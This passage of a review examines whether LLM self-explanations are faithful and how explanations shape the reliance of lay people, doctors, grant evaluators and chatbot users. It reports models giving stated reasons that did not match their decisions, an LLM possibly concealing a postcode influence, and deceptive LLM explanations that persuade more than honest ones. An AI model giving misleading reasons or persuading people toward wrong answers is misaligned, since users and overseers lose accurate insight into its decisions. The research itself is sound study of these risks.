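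A model that ignores hints is harder to manipulate, but this doesn't show that its explanations are honest. The test also covers only the influence that the researcher thought to plant. An LLM could admit that it followed the branch manager's comment without mentioning the effect of the applicant's postcode. A bank could still test for influences that worry it by changing a name or postcode in real applications and reading the explanations whenever the answer changes.

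### Predicting the next answer

A different test, counterfactual simulatability, measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the LLM will do in a similar case. Suppose the LLM refuses a loan applicant and explains that her debt ratio is too high and her income is not a problem. A reader who believes this should expect the LLM to approve an otherwise identical applicant with much less debt. If it does, the reader has learned something true about how the LLM decides.

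*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied this test to 18 models, including ones from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered questions about real records, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave, and explained its answers. The researchers paired each record with another from the same dataset that usually differed in no more than two details. Five other LLMs then predicted the model's answer for the second record, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

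gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanations and 86% with them, they have gained six points out of a possible 20, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

Across 7,000 pairs of records, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Larger models did better than very small ones, but size made no clear difference among the leading commercial models. The type of question mattered more, with an average gain of 43% for questions about diabetes and only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save.

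In one of those dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it was following "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men again, though a reader who trusted the stated principle would have expected it to continue straight. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

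The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors give the wrong answer after reading it. This happened with 6.4% of explanations from Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% from GPT-5.2 and about 15% from the weakest model. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since nobody can perfectly predict a model that changes its answers at random. But in the two models where the researchers measured this randomness, it accounted for less than half of the gap between the models' explanations and perfect ones.

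The gains might seem to show that the models were reporting their own reasons, but another experiment in the paper suggests that most of the benefit came from elsewhere. The researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. This outside model knew nothing about how the first one had decided, yet its explanations were almost as useful:

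| Family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

In every family, a model's own explanations were two to four points better than those from another model that saw only the question and the answer. This small advantage supports the view that models have some access to their own workings. But the other model's explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the gain. LLMs seem to weigh symptoms and salaries in similar ways, so one model's sensible guess is a fairly good guide to how another decides.

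These predictors were all LLMs, but explanations can help people too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants predicted its answers to altered versions of the questions more accurately after reading its explanations. In a parallel experiment with LLM judges, short reasons given after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning. The stronger judge gained only about half as much as the weaker one, because it could predict more of the answers without help. Since the study used general-knowledge questions and an old model, it does not show how much a loan officer would learn from a current model's explanations.

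An explanation can also pass this test while giving the wrong reason. Suppose an LLM refuses applicants from poor neighbourhoods because of their postcodes but always cites their low income. Income and postcode are correlated, so a reader who believes the explanation will usually predict the next refusal correctly. She will be wrong about well-paid applicants from poor neighbourhoods, who have the strongest grounds for complaint. If such applicants are rare, these errors will barely affect the average score.

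### What each kind of explanation can claim

A bank that uses an LLM to put SHAP attributions into words, and checks every letter against the applicant's numbers, can tell each applicant which factors raised or lowered her score the most, in order, according to SHAP. It can't tell her what to change unless it has rerun the model to test the change. It also can't vouch for background the LLM adds, such as why debt is risky, unless someone at the bank has approved that text. If the bank doesn't check each letter, it can only quote an average error rate, and the tables above show how much that rate depends on the LLM.

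A bank that lets an LLM both make and explain its decisions can claim less. It could honestly write, "The AI system gave this reason when we asked. Its reasons often help to predict its decisions, but this one may not be what led to yours." Few applicants would find that satisfying. An applicant cannot tell from an average gain of 30% whether her own letter is misleading, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* cautions that average scores may not be enough where safety is critical.

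A bank that uses an LLM to decide loan applications could make a stronger claim about why it rejected an applicant by testing the LLM's stated reason before sending it to her. If the LLM gives her debt ratio as the reason, the bank can lower that figure in her application and ask the LLM for a new decision several times. If the LLM starts approving the loan, the bank can tell her that less debt would have got her the loan, with the new decisions as evidence. If the LLM keeps refusing, the bank should not tell her this.

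## How the explanations affect patients and doctors

Even when an explanation matches the AI's decision, researchers still need to test how patients and doctors act on it. Two experiments published in 2026 did this, and their results seem to disagree. In one, people without medical training accepted more wrong diagnoses when an LLM explained them. In the other, radiologists made better diagnoses when an LLM set out its reasoning step by step. The experiments had different readers and tasks, and their best-known figures measure different things. One experiment separates the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong, while the other mainly reports an average.

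### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

Each lay participant judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The photographs came from a pool with equal numbers of melanomas and moles, and of light and dark skin. An image classifier gave a prediction for each photograph. The researchers chose the photographs so that every participant saw 10 right predictions and two wrong ones, an accuracy of 83.3%, which was close to the classifier's actual accuracy.

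Participants received one of four kinds of help at random. Some saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the classifier, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a short explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. This is how many percentage points their accuracy changed after they saw the help:

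| Kind of help | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the LLM's explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away another 6.5 when it was wrong. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself, but the gap between right and wrong cases was significantly wider with the explanations than with the prediction alone. This suggests that the explanations made people follow the AI more, though the size of the effect is still uncertain.

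The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's prediction, and asked it to explain that prediction to a lay person. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier worked, so Sarkar would call its text an exoplanation. The heat maps and similar photographs, which did come from the classifier, seem to have persuaded people less.

Xu and colleagues instructed GPT-4V to list only the criteria it was certain of and to say nothing else. They acknowledge that this may have made its tone more confident, so an LLM that expresses doubt might mislead fewer people.

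In one case, the classifier mistook an odd-looking but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Participants had learned in a tutorial before the test that an uneven shape is a warning sign, so the explanation probably sounded correct to them. GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but it often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see.

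People also followed poor explanations. Three dermatologists rated the heat maps, similar photographs and LLM explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation was rated low, people's accuracy rose 9 to 12 points more with the LLM's text than with the heat maps or photographs. This resembles a placebo effect, since the text helped even when experts thought its reasons were poor.

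When the AI was wrong, even highly rated LLM explanations lowered accuracy, by 12 points more than highly rated heat maps did. An explanation can describe a photograph accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis. But the study made many comparisons like this one, so any single result could be due to chance.

When the AI was wrong, participants who read an LLM explanation were also worse than the others at judging whether their own answers were right. This matters outside the experiment because someone who feels unsure about a mole may see a doctor anyway.

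### The break-even point

The explanations raised average accuracy because the AI was usually right. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, adding an explanation to the prediction gains 4.8 points in a share *a* of cases and loses 6.5 points in the rest. It therefore improves the average when

4.8 × a > 6.5 × (1 − a)

The explanation produces a net gain when *a*, the share of predictions that are right, is above 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 58%. At the experiment's 83.3%, the explanation adds 4.0 points through the right predictions and subtracts 1.1 through the wrong ones, for a net gain of 2.9.

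An AI that is right 58% of the time would still not be worth using for this task. By the same arithmetic, people do better with explained predictions than with no help only if the AI is right more than 61% of the time (21.1 ÷ 34.5). Without explanations, the threshold is 63% (14.6 ÷ 23.2). If the AI were right 60% of the time, people would do slightly better with explanations than without them, but they would do best without the AI.

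These thresholds depend on the effects staying the same at every level of accuracy, but the experiment tested lay people at only one level. If an AI made frequent mistakes, people would probably notice some of them and trust it less. If it were right 99% of the time, they might stop checking it, and each remaining error would do more harm than indicated in the table.

In 1,000 cases like those in the experiment, the AI would be right about 833 times and wrong about 167 times. Adding the explanation would lead to about 40 more right answers in the cases where the AI was right and 11 more wrong answers in the cases where it was wrong.

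Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a wrong prediction hurts people's performance more than a right one helps. She said average performance improved because the team could train a very good model for this task.

### Whether a better average is enough

A patient doesn't know in advance whether the AI will be right about her mole. If it is as likely to be right about hers as about anyone else's, the explanation makes her more likely to reach the right answer, so she has a reason to want it even though it will mislead some people. Patients accept drugs with side effects for similar reasons.

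But a drug comes with a list of its side effects, and patients who suffer them can often tell. An explanation of a wrong diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe the diagnosis is right.

Judging explanations by average accuracy also favors those that make people obey the AI. Participants averaged 69.7% without AI help and 75.8% with help of any kind, but they would have reached 83.3% if they had all simply copied the AI. By this measure, the best explanation is one that nobody questions, whatever it contains. A hospital that thinks patients should follow its AI can say so and publish the error rate, which lets patients decide how far to trust it. Persuading them with reasons they can't judge may produce the same average accuracy, but it takes that decision away from them.

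Patients also aren't equally likely to benefit. Xu and colleagues found that the classifier performed poorly on unusual symptoms and unexpected features in the photographs, where people sometimes did better. Someone with an odd-looking mole would therefore be less likely to benefit and more likely to be harmed.

The same could happen with skin colour. The researchers trained their classifier to work about equally well on light and dark skin, and the gap in accuracy was 2.1 percentage points, compared with 9.1 points under a standard training method. With a classifier trained the standard way, persuasive explanations would mislead one group of patients more often than the other.

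The participants who most needed help were also the easiest to mislead. The researchers called participants deferential if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. Before seeing the AI's advice, these participants were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. They also gained more from the AI on average, so taking it away to protect them would leave most of them worse off.

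An explanation that gives better results on average is acceptable if no alternative offers similar benefits with less harm, but the similar photographs may do so. Their overall gain was only 1.4 points smaller than that of the LLM's text, and they caused 4.1 points less harm when the AI was wrong. The study was too small to confirm these differences, but a developer could test them in a larger one.

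### Missed melanomas and false alarms

The averages give equal weight to two mistakes with very different consequences. A false alarm about a harmless mole worries the patient and leads to an appointment and perhaps a biopsy, but a doctor will usually look at the mole and correct the mistake. A missed melanoma can be fatal, because the patient may not see a doctor until the cancer has spread.

In the experiment, AI help raised lay people's accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points. It raised their accuracy on melanomas by 0.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. The AI spared people false alarms, but there is no good evidence that it helped them find cancers.

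These two figures combine all four kinds of help, and the study does not report them for the LLM's explanations alone. Those missing figures could show whether the explanations are worth having. Suppose all 40 of the additional right answers in 1,000 cases were avoided false alarms and all 11 of the additional wrong ones were missed melanomas. The explanations would then do more good than harm only if a missed melanoma were less than 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio few patients would accept.

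In the opposite case, the explanation would help people find 40 more melanomas but cause 11 more false alarms, and would clearly be worth having. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, so anyone who offers an app like this should report missed melanomas and false alarms separately for each kind of explanation.

Average accuracy would be even less informative in everyday use, because most moles are harmless. If one in 100 were a melanoma, an app that called every mole harmless would be 99% accurate and miss every cancer.

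### Primary care doctors and skin diseases

The 153 doctors had a harder task than the lay people. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions, without the patients' histories, and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The doctors' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without the AI and 33% with it.

The doctors' accuracy rose least with the LLM's explanations, by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 with the prediction alone, 21.6 with heat maps and 21.0 with similar photographs. The 8.1-point gap between the prediction alone and the LLM's explanations is not statistically significant (DHInsights, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*, 2026). The explanations may have made no difference, or they may have distracted the doctors.

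When the AI was wrong, no kind of help changed the doctors' accuracy by more than about two points. Xu and colleagues call this resilience and think it comes from medical expertise. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, lead researcher Xuhai Xu says that an expert can judge an explanation against what she already knows, but that someone with less experience may treat it as one more reason to believe the answer.

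This account is plausible, but the accuracy figures don't establish it. The lay people lost 21 points, but the doctors could not have lost that many because their accuracy started at 11.5%. If a doctor replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, her accuracy would not change, even though she had followed bad advice.

The doctors also seem to have ignored a lot of good advice. If they had copied the AI's prediction every time, their first diagnosis would have been right in about 79% of cases instead of 33%. Even their full list of three diagnoses included the right one only about 60% of the time. People who reject much of what an AI suggests will avoid some of its mistakes, but these doctors also missed correct diagnoses through under-reliance.

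A comparison with 320 medical students gives better evidence about expertise, because the students did the same task as the doctors. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors, after adjusting for other characteristics. It was also higher among people who knew less about skin disease.

However, participants count as "deferential" if they are never right when the AI is wrong. Less skilled participants are more likely to meet this definition whether or not they defer, because they miss more cases. If the AI is wrong in two cases, a doctor who is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance (0.885²) of missing both, even if she ignores the AI.

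The explanations may also have helped the doctors judge their own accuracy. The correlation between a doctor's confidence and her accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who can tell when she is likely to be wrong can send the patient to a dermatologist, which may matter more in practice than her first guess.

The study also varied whether participants saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy for lay people or doctors. Among doctors who received LLM explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Differences in skill are a less likely explanation here because the researchers assigned the order at random. But the adjusted gap was 12 points and not statistically significant. Among lay people, the share was an average of 8.4 points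 higher when the AI's answer came first, also not a significant difference. These results give some support to asking users to decide before they see the AI's answer, but they do not show that doing so prevents errors.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, studied doctors working in their own specialty. They gave 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, 20 real cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis.

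One group worked without help, and the other three each received advice from GPT-4 in a different format. The short answer gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The list gave five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a brief reason for each. The step-by-step explanation gave one diagnosis and the reasoning for it. GPT-4 made the diagnoses itself, so these are self-explanations, unlike those in the skin study.

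In one case, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye socket and growths in her liver. The correct diagnosis was a melanoma of the eye. The step-by-step version gave a diagnosis of melanoma of the eye that had spread, with six findings in support. The short answer was that she had a cancer that had spread, probably from the eye and possibly from a melanoma. The list began with "metastatic carcinoma" and did not include melanoma of the eye.

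| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (80% counting all five) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group without help. It also did better than the short-answer group by 7.2 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2, so the true advantage could be tiny. Adjusting for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics reduced the estimate to 7.0 points, which was no longer significant at the 5% level.

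The format also affected GPT-4's diagnoses, which were right in 16 of the 20 cases when it worked step by step and in 15 when it gave a short answer. Each case counts for 5 points of a radiologist's score, so if the two formats differed on only one case, that case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation's format from the effect of GPT-4's accuracy. After they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did significantly better. They also separately analyzed the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, the radiologists scored 89.6% with the short answer, 94.0% with the step-by-step explanation and 95.8% with the list, and the step-by-step format had no significant effect. But these scores were already high, so there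 was little room for an explanation to help.

The study could have separated the two effects by showing another group of radiologists only the final diagnosis from the step-by-step version, without the reasoning. Any difference between that group and the step-by-step group would have come from reading the explanation. The distinction matters ethically, even if a hospital may not care which effect is at work because it gets both when it switches to the step-by-step prompt. If the benefit comes only from better diagnoses, the hospital could have it without showing doctors text that might mislead them.

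Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice when the LLM is wrong. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list, because the radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time whether they saw the step-by-step explanation or the short answer.

The quality of the explanation also seems to have had little influence on whether they followed correct diagnoses, as with the lay people and their poorly rated explanations. With step-by-step text, they accepted 90.8% of correct diagnoses when the explanation was correct and 94.0% when it contained errors.

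Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list of five diagnoses may have narrowed doctors' thinking by making the options look complete, as if the right answer had to be among the five. The 80% result for the list is a reason to be careful with this format, even though doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses and a list seems likely to keep their minds open.

### Why the results differ

The experiments' results differ less when compared on the same measures. Lay people were on average 2.9 points more accurate with the LLM's explanations than with the prediction alone, and radiologists were 7.2 points more accurate with them than with the short answer. When the AI was wrong, the explanations lowered lay people's accuracy by 6.5 points more than the prediction alone did, while radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often as they did with the short answer. Neither experiment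 found that explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes more than a plain answer did.

Explanations seem to have made errors worse for lay people but not for radiologists. Expertise is the obvious reason, since a radiologist can compare each step of an explanation with the scan and with hundreds of similar cases she has seen, while most of the lay people had only a short tutorial on melanoma. But the experiments cannot isolate the effect of expertise, because the tasks and explanations also differed.

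The lay people had to choose one of two answers, so an explanation only had to make one seem more likely than the other. The radiologists had to come up with a diagnosis themselves, and they had a description of the patient to check the explanation against. The primary care doctors also had to come up with diagnoses, but from a photograph alone and mostly outside their specialty. This could be why explanations that relied on visual signs helped them little.

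The explanations were also very different. In the skin study, the prompt asked for bullet points that were as short as possible, so lay people never saw a full chain of reasoning. In the radiology study, the step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the short answers. After adjusting for text length and the time radiologists took, the step-by-step explanations had an advantage of only 2.5 points over the short answers. That adjustment may remove part of the real effect, since a step-by-step explanation has to be longer than a short answer.

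In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% accurate when they also had explanations. The average gain of 2.8 points is almost the same as the lay people's 2.9. But the effect varied, as 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Explanations of skin images can therefore help specialists, but a hospital can't assume they will help every one.

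### When doctors receive wrong advice

Other studies show that expertise only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

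These radiologists started at about 80%, so they could drop much further than the primary care doctors in the skin study, and even the most experienced group lost nearly 37 points. The size of the drop may not apply to ordinary practice, because the suggestions came without an LLM's explanation and the experiment was designed to make people trust them.

Training doctors to use AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, its 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases with access to GPT-4o. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice that one group received, and that group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower, even though consulting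 the LLM was optional. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult it.

This trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it shows that doctors can be misled but not whether explanations make this worse. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* comes closer to testing that. Doctors diagnosed patients with rare blood diseases, saw an LLM's answer and tried again, then saw its reasoning and made a third attempt. When the LLM's answer was biased, the doctors often failed to improve or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, so a modest benefit is still possible, but the study doesn't support the idea that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice an LLM's errors.

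*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on LLM second opinions, reviews two more studies with similar results. In one study, LLM explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained significant errors. In the other, biased AI advice lowered doctors' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Citations may be more persuasive than reasoning. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), LLM advice raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians were wrong and the LLM was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When they were right and the LLM was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% of the time with one.

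Adding a citation persuades 43 more of every 100 physicians who should change their minds, and 57 more of every 100 who shouldn't. It therefore improves decisions on average only if the LLM is right in more than 57% of these disagreements. This is harder than being right in 57% of all cases, because it excludes the easy cases, on which the physician and the LLM agree.

The answers with and without supporting citations were for different questions, which may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not have caused the whole change. But the result challenges the view that doctors are safe from persuasive explanations because they can check them. Reviewers had judged that these citations supported the LLM's answer, so a physician who opened the source might have found nothing to warn her that the answer was wrong.

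## How the explanations affect reviewers, lenders and chatbot users

In the medical experiments, lay people who read an LLM's reasons followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Researchers have found a similar pattern among people screening funding applications and people asking a chatbot factual questions. The main exception is an experiment with logic problems, in which explanations seem to have helped people catch the AI's mistakes. Another difficulty is that people acting as loan officers often chose not to see an explanation at all.

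### Screening health projects

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, studies how GPT-4's advice affects the people who decide which competition entries go through to a closer review. It uses 48 real submissions to a 2024 health equity competition run by MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects with a social purpose. Of the 228 evaluators, 72 had ties to MIT Solve as employees, sponsors or reviewers, and 156 came from the wider community.

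The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail a project, or a recommendation with GPT-4's written reasons. Lane and colleagues describe these self-explanations as plausible narratives that give no real insight into how GPT-4 reached its recommendation.

The team has revised its findings over time, and the latest version is in the abstract of a November 2026 talk hosted by TECHNIS, a research group on innovation. Measured against an independent expert benchmark, evaluators' decisions improved when they saw recommendations without reasons, but not when they saw recommendations with reasons, even though they followed the latter more often. Evaluators who saw reasons were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, so they turned down substantially more projects that the experts would have let through.

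An earlier version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reported from 3,002 decisions that AI recommendations led to better screening than no AI, with or without reasons. The versions differ on whether explained recommendations are better than no AI, but both found that the reasons made evaluators follow GPT-4 more without making their decisions better than a bare recommendation did. That shared finding is safer to rely on.

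Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes the benchmark as the judgement of an expert panel, so the experiment does not show which projects would have succeeded. The 2025 version warned that written reasons may lead evaluators to reject unconventional projects with high potential, and an expert panel could make the same mistake.

Wrong rejections are also hard to discover. A funder will eventually see the results of a poor project it backs, but a good project that fails the first screening may disappear. A bank has the same problem with the applicants it refuses. If either organisation reviewed only the cases it approved, written reasons might even seem to help, because evaluators who reject more cases will presumably reject more of the weak ones too.

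In their first analysis, Lane and colleagues separated criteria that evaluators could settle with facts from criteria that called for an opinion. When GPT-4 recommended failing a project on a factual criterion, showing its reasons made no difference to how often evaluators followed the recommendation. When the criterion called for an opinion, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw the reasons. The effect was similar for evaluators with and without ties to MIT Solve, so expertise gave no visible protection. But the researchers counted anyone with such ties as an expert, including financial sponsors, which is a much looser standard than years of practice in radiology.

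The researchers also tracked mouse activity. When GPT-4 recommended failing a project on factual grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they could see its reasons. Looking closely may have exposed mistakes, or evaluators who already disagreed may have gone looking for evidence.

### Reasons and sources in chatbot answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself, and they looked for sources to check ChatGPT's responses.

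The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. They prepared Theta's replies in advance with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity so that they could vary whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it linked to sources. Every participant saw replies of each kind.

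Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when Theta gave a consistent explanation or none.

The result for sources seems to conflict with the earlier finding that citations led physicians to abandon right answers. The content of the sources may explain the difference, since the physicians' citations supported the LLM's wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' first study, participants were less likely to accept a wrong answer when the sources contained helpful information. Readers can use a link to catch a mistake only if they open it and find something that conflicts with the answer, and Kim and colleagues cite another experiment in which people rarely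 clicked on links.

ChatGPT and Perplexity had produced Theta's contradictions naturally. A better LLM will probably contradict itself less often, and a company that edits its explanations for style may remove any contradictions that remain. If the answers are still sometimes wrong, readers will have lost one of the few warning signs they are known to notice.

Explanations and sources also made people more confident in their answers and less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. For someone using a chatbot alone, a follow-up question may be the easiest way to find a mistake. But participants saw only one reply to each question, so the experiment cannot show whether follow-up questions would have helped them.

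### Explanations in conversation

Being able to ask questions does not by itself prevent over-reliance. Gaole He and colleagues compared a dashboard that explains an AI system with two chat interfaces, one rule-based and one powered by an LLM. Feustel, Rach and colleagues report in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* that the chat interfaces improved people's understanding and trust but risked making them over-rely on the system. A developer who measured only understanding would have missed that risk.

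Feustel and colleagues' own study suggests why conversation can be so convincing. They took 20 exchanges from real conversations about loan decisions and diabetes risk, in which a program had answered users from templates, and had an LLM write an alternative to each answer. Twenty people rated both versions and found the LLM's answers more coherent, plausible and useful. AI experts rated the LLM's answers as less factually correct than the template answers, while lay people rated them as more correct.

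Under the instructions, everyone had to count any information that wasn't in the supplied material as an error, however plausible. Lay people may have found this hard and taken smooth writing as a sign of accuracy. If so, a refused applicant might trust an LLM's letter more than a fixed sentence from the SHAP table, even if the fixed sentence is more accurate.

But the raters barely agreed about which answers were correct. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the three most consistent experts scored 0.02 and the three most consistent lay people scored 0.04. The experts' lower ratings may reflect a general suspicion of LLMs rather than errors they had found, so the ratings are weak evidence that the LLM's answers were less accurate.

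### Neutral, persuasive and deceptive explanations

If LLM explanations are too persuasive, a bank might try telling the LLM to write neutrally. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether tone makes a difference. They asked 320 people to judge either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts about the person. Three quarters also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

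The researchers had expected stronger persuasion to increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but their results supported neither expectation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. Only the group that read neutral explanations relied on the AI significantly more than the group that saw the prediction alone. Reliance was also somewhat higher with persuasive explanations, but not significantly. The extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, made people slower to decide and seem to have put some of them off. A neutral tone therefore isn't a safeguard, since neutral explanations increased reliance on the AI the most.

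Following a fairly accurate AI more often should improve people's decisions. In a follow-up analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation makes people follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. In 100 decisions, they gain 3.5 right answers and lose 1.5. Accuracy rises by only 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect.

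After each decision, participants found out whether they were right. Loan officers get no such feedback when they refuse a loan, so they have less chance to learn when to distrust the explanations. The researchers generated their text in March 2025. They do not expect newer models to change the pattern much, but they based this on comparing the texts, not on another experiment with people.

All of GPT-4o's explanations supported its real prediction. In 2025, Danry and colleagues tested explanations LLMs wrote to deceive people about misinformation. Marusich and colleagues report that deceptive explanations can be more persuasive than accurate ones. This may be because a deceiver can choose whichever reasons sound best, while an honest writer has to give the real ones, even if they are odd or incomplete. An insurer that wanted fewer appeals could ask an LLM for the reason customers are least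 likely to question.

### Logic problems and visual puzzles

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations even when the AI was wrong. It also noted that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations had usually used an AI much more accurate than people, so anything that made people follow the AI more would have improved their results.

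Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reduced this problem by choosing questions so that the AI was right exactly 60% of the time. In one experiment, 100 people had to find the missing panel in visual patterns. In another, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Each group of 20 got a different kind of help. These are the results for some of the groups:

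| Task and help | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles: answer and LLM explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Logic: answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic: answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
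| Logic: answer and LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Accuracy here is 60% of the first figure plus 40% of the second. The probabilities were the AI's own estimates of how likely each option was to be correct.

On the logic questions, people who saw the LLM's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group in that experiment to score above the AI's own accuracy of 60%. This is the best evidence so far that an LLM's explanations can help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

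On the puzzles, by contrast, people corrected the fewest mistakes when they had the LLM's explanation. But the differences between the kinds of help were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and none of the additions significantly improved accuracy over the AI's answer alone. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that the paper's first version announced a "Persuasion Paradox" and that an August revision dropped the phrase.

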